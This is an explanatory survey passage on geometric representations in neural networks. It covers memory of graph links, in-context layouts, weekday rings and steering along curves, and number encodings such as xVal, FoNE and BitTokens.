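A network can compare items in an order using one score per item, but most facts can't be represented as positions along a single line. For example, a network that has learned which stations are next to each other on a railway map has to store many separate links, and it can do this with or without giving the stations meaningful positions.

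### A table of links or a set of positions

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, compare these two ways of storing the fact that v is next to u. Let Φ(u) be the embedding of u, and f(u)[v] the score the network gives v as the next token after u. A lookup table, which they call associative memory, has the form

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W ≈ Σ Φ(i)Φ(j)ᵀ over all linked pairs (i, j).

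The embeddings are arbitrary vectors at nearly right angles to each other, so they contain no facts. The matrix W contains all of them, and the score is high only for pairs that are linked. In geometric memory, the score is just the inner product of two embeddings:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

There is no separate table, so the positions themselves have to reflect which items are close.

Take a chain of five items, A–B–C–D–E. A lookup table gives A a score of 1 with B and 0 with C, D and E, so it contains no sign that C is nearer to A than E is. For geometric memory, Noroozizadeh and colleagues take the positions from the graph's Laplacian. This matrix has each item's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair:

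| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The matrix's smallest eigenvalue is 0, for the eigenvector that puts every item at the same point. The next is 0.38, for the eigenvector (0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59, −0.95). This second eigenvector puts all the items in order, although the matrix records only neighbours, because it has the smallest sum of squared differences between linked items among vectors of the same length centred on zero. The sum is 0.95, and swapping the positions of B and D would raise it to 5.43.

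One coordinate isn't enough to store the links, because C is at zero, so its inner product with everything is zero. The next eigenvector, (0.81, −0.31, −1, −0.31, 0.81), gives C an inner product of 0.31 with B and D and −0.81 with A and E.

### Finding the right arm of a star

Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a path-star graph, which has many separate arms of equal length extending from a root, to test whether networks benefit from such positions. The network is given the item at the tip of an arm and must list the path from the root to that tip. Only the first step is difficult, since each later item has a single onward link. To choose the right arm with a lookup table, the network would have to trace the links from the tip back to the root, one at a time, before producing any output. If all the items in an arm have similar embeddings, the network can pick the neighbour of the root whose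 embedding is most similar to the tip's.

The graphs had 5,000 arms of 5 items (counting the root), 10,000 arms of 6 and 10,000 arms of 10. The researchers trained transformers and recurrent Mamba networks on every individual link in both directions and on the full paths for 75% of the arms. On the remaining arms, whose full paths the networks had never seen, both designs reached up to 100% accuracy. Guessing the arm would be right at most 0.02% of the time. Both designs also reached up to 100% accuracy on the first step when trained only on individual links and first steps, which removed any help from the rest of the path.

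When the prompt listed the links of a new graph each time, a transformer did no better than chance, even when the graph had only two arms. This task is harder than learning a fixed graph, whose items a network can gradually arrange during training, because it requires learning a general search procedure. Geerts and colleagues found a similar contrast between orders stored in the weights and orders given in the prompt.

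Two findings suggest that the networks succeed because of how their embeddings are positioned. In the trained networks, the item at the tip of an arm was embedded closer to the first item of its own arm than to the first items of other arms. When the researchers froze a transformer's embeddings at random values, it failed to learn the task in 50,000 passes through the data. They call this evidence preliminary, and they didn't test whether moving embeddings in a trained network would change its answers.

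The method failed with transformers trained on links in only one direction. On a harder graph in which every item branches in two, accuracy was above chance but much lower when the test paths shared no branches with the training paths.

### Why the positions are puzzling

The geometric layout appeared even in networks trained only on single links, so the need to find paths doesn't explain it. The networks also had room for a lookup table, since small versions of them with frozen embeddings still memorised every link. These versions did so within two training steps if they were wide enough, while the geometric layout took about 100 to 200 steps, so ease of learning doesn't explain the layout either.

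A spatial layout isn't necessarily more compact than a lookup table, either. A table takes about |E| log₂|V| bits to store |E| links between |V| items, and twice that if it stores both directions. For a ring of 15 items, the table takes 59 bits for one direction or 117 for both, while positions in a plane take about 87 bits by the researchers' estimate.

Training settings affect whether a network learns a geometric layout or a lookup table. Without weight decay, a small network with small initial embeddings learned a geometric layout of a ring. With much larger initial embeddings and a low learning rate, it learned a lookup table instead. Strong weight decay or a higher learning rate restored the geometric layout. Networks therefore tend to learn the geometric layout but don't always do so, and the size of the initial embeddings may partly explain this tendency.

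To see where the layout comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a version of Node2Vec, a method that gives the items of a graph embeddings with high inner products between neighbours. Their version has no matrix between the embeddings, so it can't form an ordinary lookup table. If V holds the embeddings, each training step changes them by

ΔV = ηCV, where C = (Q − P) + (Q − P)ᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate, Q holds the true probabilities of each neighbour and P holds the predicted ones. At first, nearly all the eigenvalues of C are negative, so the embeddings shrink along their eigenvectors. The eigenvalues for slow waves, such as the one that ordered the chain, soon reach zero, so these waves stop shrinking while faster waves fade away. The network had 100 dimensions available for the ring but used only two. By contrast, Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder lost its circle of months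 when it had enough dimensions.

This explains how a network can learn a global layout from single links even when it has enough dimensions. The explanation assumes that the eigenvectors stay the same during training, which the researchers observed but didn't prove. It also doesn't explain why a transformer learns positions rather than a lookup table, since this version of Node2Vec can't learn a lookup table. The transformers' layouts were less tidy than Node2Vec's, and the researchers suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of memory.

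### Facts without any neighbours

Embeddings can also store facts that have no overall structure. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings between subjects and attributes, with a different pairing for each relation. Each subject's embedding became a sum of the vectors for its attributes, and the MLP picked out the requested attribute. The researchers prove that the number of dimensions only has to grow logarithmically.

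They then gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded different facts and left the MLP unchanged. The MLP answered correctly without further training, so the facts were in the embeddings and not in the MLP. This is stronger causal evidence than the frozen embeddings provide. But these embeddings can't help a network infer new links the way the arms of a star can, because the facts are random pairings and one can't be predicted from another.

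### What positions cost

Retrieval from positions is approximate. On the chain's first coordinate, A scores 0.90 with itself and 0.56 with B, so a network that picked the highest score would answer that A is next to A. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that deeper networks can correct this by adding directions along which neighbours alternate between positive and negative values. Loss of precision is a risk when a network uses few dimensions, but they did not observe it in their small networks, which recalled every link.

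A spatial layout could also lead to invented associations, because two items with similar neighbours can get a high score even if no fact links them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues raise this possibility and cite earlier work, but they didn't test it.

There is more evidence that editing one fact can disturb others. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) examines methods that change a single fact in a trained network. Its hypothesis is that they distort the layout of related items, and that the damage grows with the distance between the old fact and the new one. It measures the distortion as

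R = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖,

where D and D* contain the distances between all pairs of items before and after the edit. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite its finding that editing becomes difficult when a network has memorised cyclic graphs.

A large R isn't enough to show that an edit damaged other facts. On the first coordinate of the chain, moving E to D's position gives R = 0.21 and moving it to A's gives 0.71, though the other four items stay in place in both cases. Showing damage would also require checking the distances among the unedited items.

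### Layouts that form while a model reads

Language models can also form a layout from a prompt, without any change to their weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a four-by-four grid. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B with a long sequence of words from a random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. They averaged the recent activations for each word at layer 26 and plotted the first two principal components. After enough words, the plot showed the grid. When the prompt instead contained pairs of neighbouring words from a ring, the plot showed a ring.

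To measure this, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. This sum, called the Dirichlet energy, is the same one that the chain's eigenvector minimises. They proved that if the activations minimise this energy without collapsing to a point or a line, the activations' first two principal components are the graph's leading non-constant eigenvectors. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting a valid next word, so they concluded that the new layout enables the predictions.

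The new layout doesn't erase the existing one. When Park and colleagues put the weekdays on a ring in a shuffled order, the first two components still showed the weekdays in their usual circle, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model nevertheless learned to follow the shuffled order.

### A by-product of copying

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the next position, and induction heads use that information to find which word followed the current one earlier. If "apple bird" appeared before, the model predicts "bird" the next time it reads "apple". In a random walk, any word that has followed "apple" is a valid next word.

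Arditi tested this by switching off heads in Llama 3.1 8B and measuring the probability it gave to valid words.

| Heads switched off | Probability of a valid next word | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | No |

Without its main induction heads, the model still had the grid but made much worse predictions, so the layout alone isn't enough.

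The previous-token heads may also create the grid. Arditi gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. One step produced a clear grid. In the chain, A's new vector would be A + B and C's would be C + (B + D)/2. Both contain part of B, so items two links apart become more similar. This doesn't explain why the grid in Llama appears only after many words, when previous-token heads are active from the start. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replicated the layout and tried to reconcile the two accounts.

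Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying is only part of the mechanism. They mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words and found the two layouts in perpendicular subspaces. They then patched the last activation from a prompt about one graph into a prompt about the other. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for the first graph's neighbours, including for links that the second prompt never showed.

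This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems. The patched activation came from a prompt long enough to have shown most of those links, so the model could have copied the answer from that prompt. Steering along the average difference between the graphs recovered 45% of the preference but worked much less well for the unseen links. The researchers' normalised Dirichlet energy also rose slightly as the ring prompt got longer, from 0.785 to 0.828, although a lower value would mean neighbours had moved closer.

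### Using a layout for something else

A model that can use a layout learned from a prompt should be able to answer other questions about it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The models reliably predicted valid next words when the walk through the grid or line was the start of their own reply. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message, where other tokens separated its last word from the answer. The layout was equally clear in both cases. This fits Arditi's explanation, because an induction circuit looks up what followed the current token earlier in the text, and the last word of the walk was no longer the current token when the walk was in the user's message.

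In a harder test, the prompt continued with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. Their best accuracy was about 40% on the four-by-four grid, for rules of one or two steps. For one-step rules, choosing at random among the words that had appeared next to the new word would give 33%.

The models could often apply the rules when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, and some scored above 75% on the small grid, so understanding the rules was at most part of the difficulty. The layout also became less clear when the words appeared again in the examples. Lepori and colleagues conclude that layouts learned from a prompt are largely "inert", meaning they are present but the model doesn't use them.

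Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines but poorly on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk on a grid, they often, but not always, identified it. The researchers couldn't examine these models' activations, so the results don't show how the models lay out these structures internally.

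### Retrieving an item by its place in a list

A simpler kind of position is an item's place in a list. Suppose a prompt lists who loves what, and then asks what Tim loves. The model could find Tim's place in the list and retrieve the item at that place. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed a patching experiment to separate this from two alternatives. One of their examples uses these lists:

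| Place | Original prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The original prompt asks about Tim and the other asks about Ann. The researchers patched the activation at the last token of the other prompt into the original. If that activation contains Ann's position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it contains the name Ann, the answer should be "ale", and if it contains a direct pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

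When the list had 20 pairs or groups, place determined the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the model relied more on names and pointers. Many of the remaining answers were items near the right place, which suggests that the model represented place only roughly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar patterns in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula that combined all three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the models' output probabilities.

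The errors resemble those of a layout in which neighbouring places overlap, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts do. But the researchers replaced the whole activation, so they didn't establish what shape the places form. The balance between mechanisms may also depend on how a transformer encodes token positions. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) studies this using the ratio of answers based on place to answers based on names or pointers.

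### Numbers in text search

Search systems often represent each passage as a single embedding and return the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. This works for numbers only if differences in value noticeably change the similarity. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on choosing the text that matched a query's numerical details. Their average accuracy was 54%, and guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, about 5 points more than those built on older encoder designs.

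The number's format also mattered. Accuracy was 62% for decimals such as 0.5 but no better than chance for four-digit whole numbers. The models treated 8% and 0.08 differently, although the values are equal.

These results are consistent with the finding that probes can read numbers from language models. A probe can pick out the few directions that encode a number, while a similarity score combines all the directions, most of which may reflect the passage's topic and wording. Even if embeddings placed numbers perfectly along a line, similarity wouldn't be enough for many searches. A search for "laptops with more than 50 gigabytes of storage" should return a laptop with 500 gigabytes and not one with 49, even though 49 is closer to 50.

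During training, *NumColBERT* (2026) moves passages that meet a query's numerical condition closer to the query in the embedding space and moves the others further away. This improved searches with numerical conditions without changing how the system compares embeddings.

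## Do the positions between known values mean anything?

A weekday circle in a language model consists of seven points, one for each day. Researchers add the arcs between them by fitting a curve, which is possible for any seven points. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday could represent midnight, doubt about which day it is, or nothing. Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that such points have a meaning. Steering along a curve often relies on this assumption, because most steps land between known values.

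### The case for a meaningful path

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their weekday curve using 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They reduced the activations at the last token to 64 principal components, averaged them by answer, and drew a cubic spline (a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces) exactly through the seven averages.

They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities for the seven days, with one extra entry for all other tokens. They first took the square root of each probability, so that the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q becomes the Hellinger distance, ‖√p − √q‖/√2. The first two results columns in the table show how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve.

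| Task | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation when steering along the curve | Deviation when steering straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The weekday correlation provides little evidence about the arcs because 84 of the 91 points compared came from the fitted curve rather than the model. Seven averages form only 21 pairs, so the researchers added four points from the curve between each pair.

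The last two columns come from an experiment in which Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one value's average to another's in 50 steps and recorded the output at each step. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. The deviation is the sum over all steps of −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), where p is the recorded output and q is the closest point on the output curve. On average, it was about 2.8 times as large for steering along a straight line as for steering along the curve.

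The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24.

These results show that the curve is a better route than a straight line, but seven isolated states could produce the same pattern. Suppose each day had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and the space between them meant nothing. A curve through Tuesday's average would still produce "Tuesday" at that point. A straight line from Monday to Thursday would have no component in Tuesday's direction, so the output would jump from "Monday" to "Thursday". If the days instead lay on a flat circle and the output depended only on the angle, even the straight line would pass Tuesday and Wednesday in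 order. A fairer comparison would be a path of straight segments from each day's average to the next, which visits the same known values without assuming a smooth curve.

Straight steering also replaced the prompt's whole activation, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 components and kept the rest. This could explain some of the difference in the outputs.

### Seven plateaus

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve at a much earlier point in Llama 3.1 8B, the weekday's own token in layer 2. They used sentences that don't ask for a day, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the activation around the ring in equal steps and measured the effect at the end of the sentence, both in layer 28 and in the output. Each step changed the model's response very little near a weekday but a lot between weekdays, so the response looked like a staircase.

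They also measured sensitivity, which is how much a very small change in layer 2 alters the activation in layer 28. The table shows sensitivity between the days divided by sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
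| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama, the regions of low sensitivity extend outwards from the centre through each weekday, like seven spokes. Earlier work found that models tend to be less sensitive around the activations they normally produce, so Gupta and colleagues interpret the arcs between weekdays as activations the model rarely produces. The table only partly supports this interpretation. The large ratios are for movement along the ring, where steps would appear whenever later layers sort the activation into one of seven days. The other ratios are better evidence of whether activations on the arcs are rare, and they are modest in Llama and Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL. The researchers acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of normal activations.

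When Gupta and colleagues excluded the seven weekday tokens from the output, the staircase became weaker but remained. Having those seven tokens to choose from therefore does not fully explain it.

### Time of day and uncertainty

If the arcs between days have a meaning, some input should place the activation on them. Time of day is an obvious candidate, because Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the point slightly towards Tuesday. On an evenly spaced ring of seven days, 24 hours would cover about 51 degrees, so if noon lay at the day's own position, 11 p.m. should lie about 24 degrees past it. The largest shift that Gupta and colleagues found for a clock time was 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

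The model represents the hour, but in a different direction. Across sentences such as "It was 9pm on Monday", the first principal component tracked the hour and was almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays. The researchers then steered prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the same distance along the direction that separates "late" from "early" made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. This is good evidence that the ring doesn't represent time of day.

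To test the effect of uncertainty, Gupta and colleagues used 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activation stayed near one day's spoke and moved 21 to 27% of the way towards the centre. It didn't move around the ring from one day to the other.

However, positions on a ring can't represent most kinds of uncertainty. The position halfway between Monday and Wednesday is Tuesday, so it can't also mean "Monday or Wednesday". The arcs between days could only represent uncertainty between neighbouring days, and the test is least clear for those pairs because their two groups of activations are too close together to separate cleanly.

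In their last test, Gupta and colleagues looked for anything else that might fill the arcs between weekdays. They collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, then used about a third to find the weekday plane and analysed the rest. Activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, which was wide given that neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared, so most of the scatter had come from the context moving all seven days together. The subtraction would not have hidden a context that rotated the days around the ring, because rotating seven evenly spaced points around their centre doesn't change their average.

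The excerpts can't rule out every meaning for the positions between known values. English often puts the time after the day, as in "Monday night", and a model processing "Monday" can't use the word that comes next.

### Layer 2 and layer 28

The two studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, steering at the weekday's token in layer 2 again produced a stepwise change, while steering at the last token in layer 28 produced a smooth one.

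In "What day is two days after Monday?", the activation at the weekday's token represents Monday, while the one at the last token in layer 28 represents the answer, Wednesday. Steering the weekday's token worked in about 70% of cases up to layer 14 and never worked from layer 22 onward. Steering the last token had no effect before layer 18 and worked in 83% of cases by layer 31. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama combines the day and the offset in layer 18.

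Layer 28 is only a few layers before the model converts the activation into probabilities, so a position between two answers can split the probability between them, and moving the activation gradually changes the split. After layer 2, many layers remain that can pull an intermediate position towards one day or the other. Both groups' measurements can be correct, but smooth steering near the output doesn't show that the model already represented the weekday as a continuous value.

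Researchers still dispute whether the arcs in layer 28 represent "partly Tuesday, partly Wednesday" in normal use. Gupta and colleagues read their uncertain sentences at the final full stop rather than where the model was about to name a day. To settle the question, researchers would need to give the model prompts that leave it undecided between two neighbouring answers and check whether the activation at the last token falls on the arc without steering.

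### Decimals in embedding models

Decimals seem a better test of continuity, since there is always another one between any two. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues (2025) tested seven embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, of the kind used for text search. For numbers between 0 and 1 with up to 20 decimal places, a linear probe recovered the value with an R² of at least 0.95. But the first principal component never explained more than about 40% of the variance. The researchers had expected nearly 100% from a continuous representation, because a number varies in only one way.

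This criterion tests whether the numbers lie along a straight line, not whether the layout is continuous. If values from 0 to 1 were spaced evenly around a circle, small changes in value would always produce small movements, yet the first component would explain only half the variance. If all numbers below 0.5 shared one point and all the others shared a second, the first component would explain all of it, even though the position jumps at 0.5.

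The share of variance also fell as the researchers added decimal places. This is unsurprising, because the twentieth decimal place hardly affects a number's value but changes the text the model reads. The result for negative numbers is more relevant to continuity. For whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, the first component mostly separated negative from positive, which suggests a gap between −1 and 1. A direct test would compare pairs such as 0.4999 and 0.5000, which are close in value but share few digits.

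### How well curved steering works elsewhere

In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) steered models to random points along a weekday curve, including points between the days, while the models answered unrelated requests. Another language model judged the results. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines whether the text mentioned a weekday, how fluent it was, whether it still answered the request and how many different days appeared.

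| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days left out of the fit | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Random points in the best flat subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Asking the model to mention a weekday | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Points on the curve scored well, but random points in a flat region around the weekdays' average scored about as well, and better in Llama. Much of the space around the seven days therefore produces weekdays, on or off the curve. The score also counts any weekday as a success, so it can't show whether a point between two days has its own meaning.

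The fitted curve may not be the best route either. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) used the same four tasks and layer 28 as Wurgaft and colleagues, but learned paths from differences between the model's outputs. Their method wasn't given information about which prompts belonged to which day or that the days form a cycle. Their paths gave more natural outputs than the earlier methods on weekdays, by a factor of 12, and on months, by a factor of 2.4, but did worse on letters and ages. The researchers explicitly avoid claiming that a true smooth manifold exists, because their data consist of clusters around a few hundred facts, but they regard the curve as a useful approximation.

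Curved steering can also help with traits that have no known sequence of values. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that it changed traits such as power-seeking in two small models better than straight steering did. As evidence of curvature, the paper reports that the shortest path through a learned map of the activations was often much longer than the straight-line distance. But the method also lengthens paths through regions where it has little data, so a long path may reflect empty space between two groups of activations rather than a meaningful curve.

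### Which quantities could be continuous

A network is more likely to represent a quantity as continuous if it regularly receives intermediate values and has to treat them differently, as it does with the position of a moving object. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car driving in a valley. When they steered the car's position along the fitted curve, the network drew the car at successive places up the hill. When they steered along a straight line instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. The curve was fitted to activations from a car that had moved through the places in between, so it was supported by far more data than a curve through seven weekdays.

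Language models can also represent a continuous quantity that they infer from text. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers from a bell curve with a mean between 300 and 700. The model learned to predict numbers with the right mean and spread, and its activations for different means formed a curve. The researchers trained linear probes to recognise particular means and could estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400, which is evidence that the position between two known values corresponds to a real value. When they steered from 300 towards 700 in a straight line, the predictions near 500 were far too spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to the original. This steering was in the last layer, so it has the same limitation as steering weekdays in layer 28.

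Positions between known numbers may also have meaning when a model compares sizes. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B picks the larger of two numbers. The model's numbers lie on a curve, but it compares them using one straight direction for each of the two, and these directions form a plane. Moving the activation around this plane changed the probability of each answer predictably, and the boundary between the answers was close to where the two numbers are equal. For this task, a point between 45 and 46 can therefore mean a value larger than 45 and smaller than 46. This doesn't show that the model could write 45.5 from that point.

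By the same reasoning, weekdays and letters are poor candidates for meaningful in-between positions, since no text mentions a letter between D and E. Months are more promising because they contain dates. Modell and colleagues found that the 365 dates of the year form a loop in an embedding model. If a language model's months lie on a similar loop, 15 March should fall about halfway between 1 March and 1 April.

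A researcher could test this by fitting the curve only to the first day of each month and checking whether the model's own activation for 15 March lies on it. They could then move the activation for 1 March halfway to 1 April, in an early layer, and ask the model how many days remain until 1 April. If positions between the two dates are meaningful, the answer should be 15 or 16, and it should fall steadily as the point moves along the curve. If the model has only separate states, the answer should stay near 31 and then drop suddenly to 0.

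## Does building in or training a better layout improve performance?

In the work described so far, researchers examined layouts that networks had formed on their own. They can also choose the layout, either by fixing how a network represents numbers before training or by training an existing model until its activations match an ideal shape. If the layout matters for a calculation, a better one should lead to better answers.

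### One direction scaled by value

The simplest design puts every number on a straight line. *xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) replaces each number in a text with the same placeholder token and multiplies that token's embedding u by the number's value. The number 37 becomes 37u, and 37.5 lies halfway between 37 and 38. When the model outputs the placeholder, a separate part of the network supplies a single value for it. A small change in an input number therefore causes only a small change in the output, so the design gives meaning to positions between known values.

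Transformers rescale each activation to a standard length, which makes large numbers hard to tell apart. Suppose the model represents a number x by adding xu to a position vector, where u and the position vector are perpendicular and both have length 1. After rescaling, the part along u is x/√(1 + x²), which is 0.99963 for 37 and 0.99965 for 38. Researchers therefore have to scale the numbers to a small range first, about −5 to 5. Dividing 37 and 38 by 20 changes the results to 0.880 and 0.885, which are easier to tell apart. But a single line still can't represent both very large and very small numbers precisely.

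Golkar and colleagues designed xVal for scientific data. When they trained small transformers to forecast temperatures at weather stations, xVal's mean squared error was 0.0043, compared with 0.0045 for the best method that treats numbers as text. Training with xVal took 9 hours instead of 19.

The researchers trained networks on simulated planetary orbits, leaving out orbit sizes between 1 and 1.16, and then tested them on sizes in that gap. xVal's error was 0.00016, compared with 0.0041 for the best text-based method. Most of the text-based networks output only values they had seen in training. Outside the gap, however, three of the four text-based methods had lower errors than xVal. Every method did badly at inferring a planet's mass, and xVal did worst. The researchers suspect that the data leave the mass very uncertain, and that a network that outputs a single value can't represent that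 uncertainty.

### One circle for each digit

After finding that GPT-2 XL uses waves to add, much the same team built waves into the embeddings. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives each digit a Fourier feature, with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and shorter periods for decimals. The number 37 becomes (−0.31, −0.95) for period 10 and (−0.68, 0.73) for period 100. These are the same angles as on GPT-J's helix, but FoNE has no linear component for size. The researchers read each digit of the answer by comparing two entries of the final activation with ten evenly spaced points on a circle.

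Rescaling a FoNE embedding does little harm because it changes all the radii equally and leaves the angles unchanged. Storing the digits directly would be less robust, since 888 would become (8, 8, 8) and 999 would become (9, 9, 9), which differ only in scale. Networks with such direct codes reached 99.3% accuracy on addition after 100 passes through the data, and FoNE did better after 6.

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on numbers with at most six digits and counted only exact answers.

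| Number format | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| One token per digit | 99.9% | 99.7% | 81.2% |
| Up to three digits per token | 97.9% | 91.7% | 8.1% |
| xVal | 0.4% | 3.4% | 0% |

FoNE also needed less data, reaching 99% accuracy on decimal addition with 6,400 examples, while the formats that split numbers into tokens needed 409,600. Pretrained models also have circles with periods 2 and 5, but adding these to FoNE made almost no difference. Accuracy fell below 5% when FoNE used only remainders after division by 5, because digits such as 2 and 7 then share a position.

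Abacus embeddings, an earlier design that McLeish and others introduced in 2024, instead keep one token per digit and add a vector for the digit's place in the number. This helps the model line up units with units and tens with tens. Zhou and colleagues combined the two designs by replacing the vectors for the digits 0 to 9 with points on a circle. They trained models on sums of numbers with up to 10 digits and tested them on numbers with up to 50, and the combination consistently did better than Abacus alone.

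### Why multiplication is harder on circles

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) argue that circles suit addition but not multiplication. To compute 37 + 48, a network can add the angles on each circle separately, without carrying anything between circles. On the period-10 circle, 252 + 288 degrees gives 180 degrees after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the period-100 circle, 133.2 + 172.8 degrees gives 306 degrees, the position of 85.

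Multiplication has no such rule. According to Kreitner and colleagues, the network has to recover the digits from the angles, multiply them in pairs, carry, and convert the result back into angles. They also offer a proof that each circle of the product depends on many circles of the inputs, but the period-10 circle is an exception for whole numbers. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so the inputs' period-10 circles are enough to find that 37 × 48 ends in 6. The argument is more convincing for the other digits and for decimals.

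Their alternative, BitTokens, uses the binary format in which computers store decimal numbers. In binary, 37 is 1.00101 × 2⁵, and its code has three parts:

- The sign is 0, for a positive number.
- The exponent is 10000000100, which is 5 plus a fixed offset of 1,023.
- The fraction is 00101 followed by 47 zeros.

Each of the 64 bits gets its own dimension, with −1 in place of 0. To multiply two numbers, a network can add the exponents, multiply the fractions and compare the signs, all from bits it can read directly. The researchers also append the code for the reciprocal, here 1/37, to make division easier.

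They trained transformers with 117 million parameters on text and six number tasks together. The numbers ranged from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in size and had up to 15 significant digits. The table shows how often the answers were exactly right on five of the tasks.

| Task | xVal | FoNE | One token per digit | Up to three digits per token | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 0.2% | 76.7% | 96.2% | 92.6% | 97.7% |
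| Multiplication | 3.0% | 16.4% | 78.4% | 29.0% | 97.8% |
| Division | 1.3% | 13.6% | 51.4% | 37.9% | 98.2% |
| Largest or smallest in a list | 0.1% | 85.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Which interval a number is in | 32.4% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100% |

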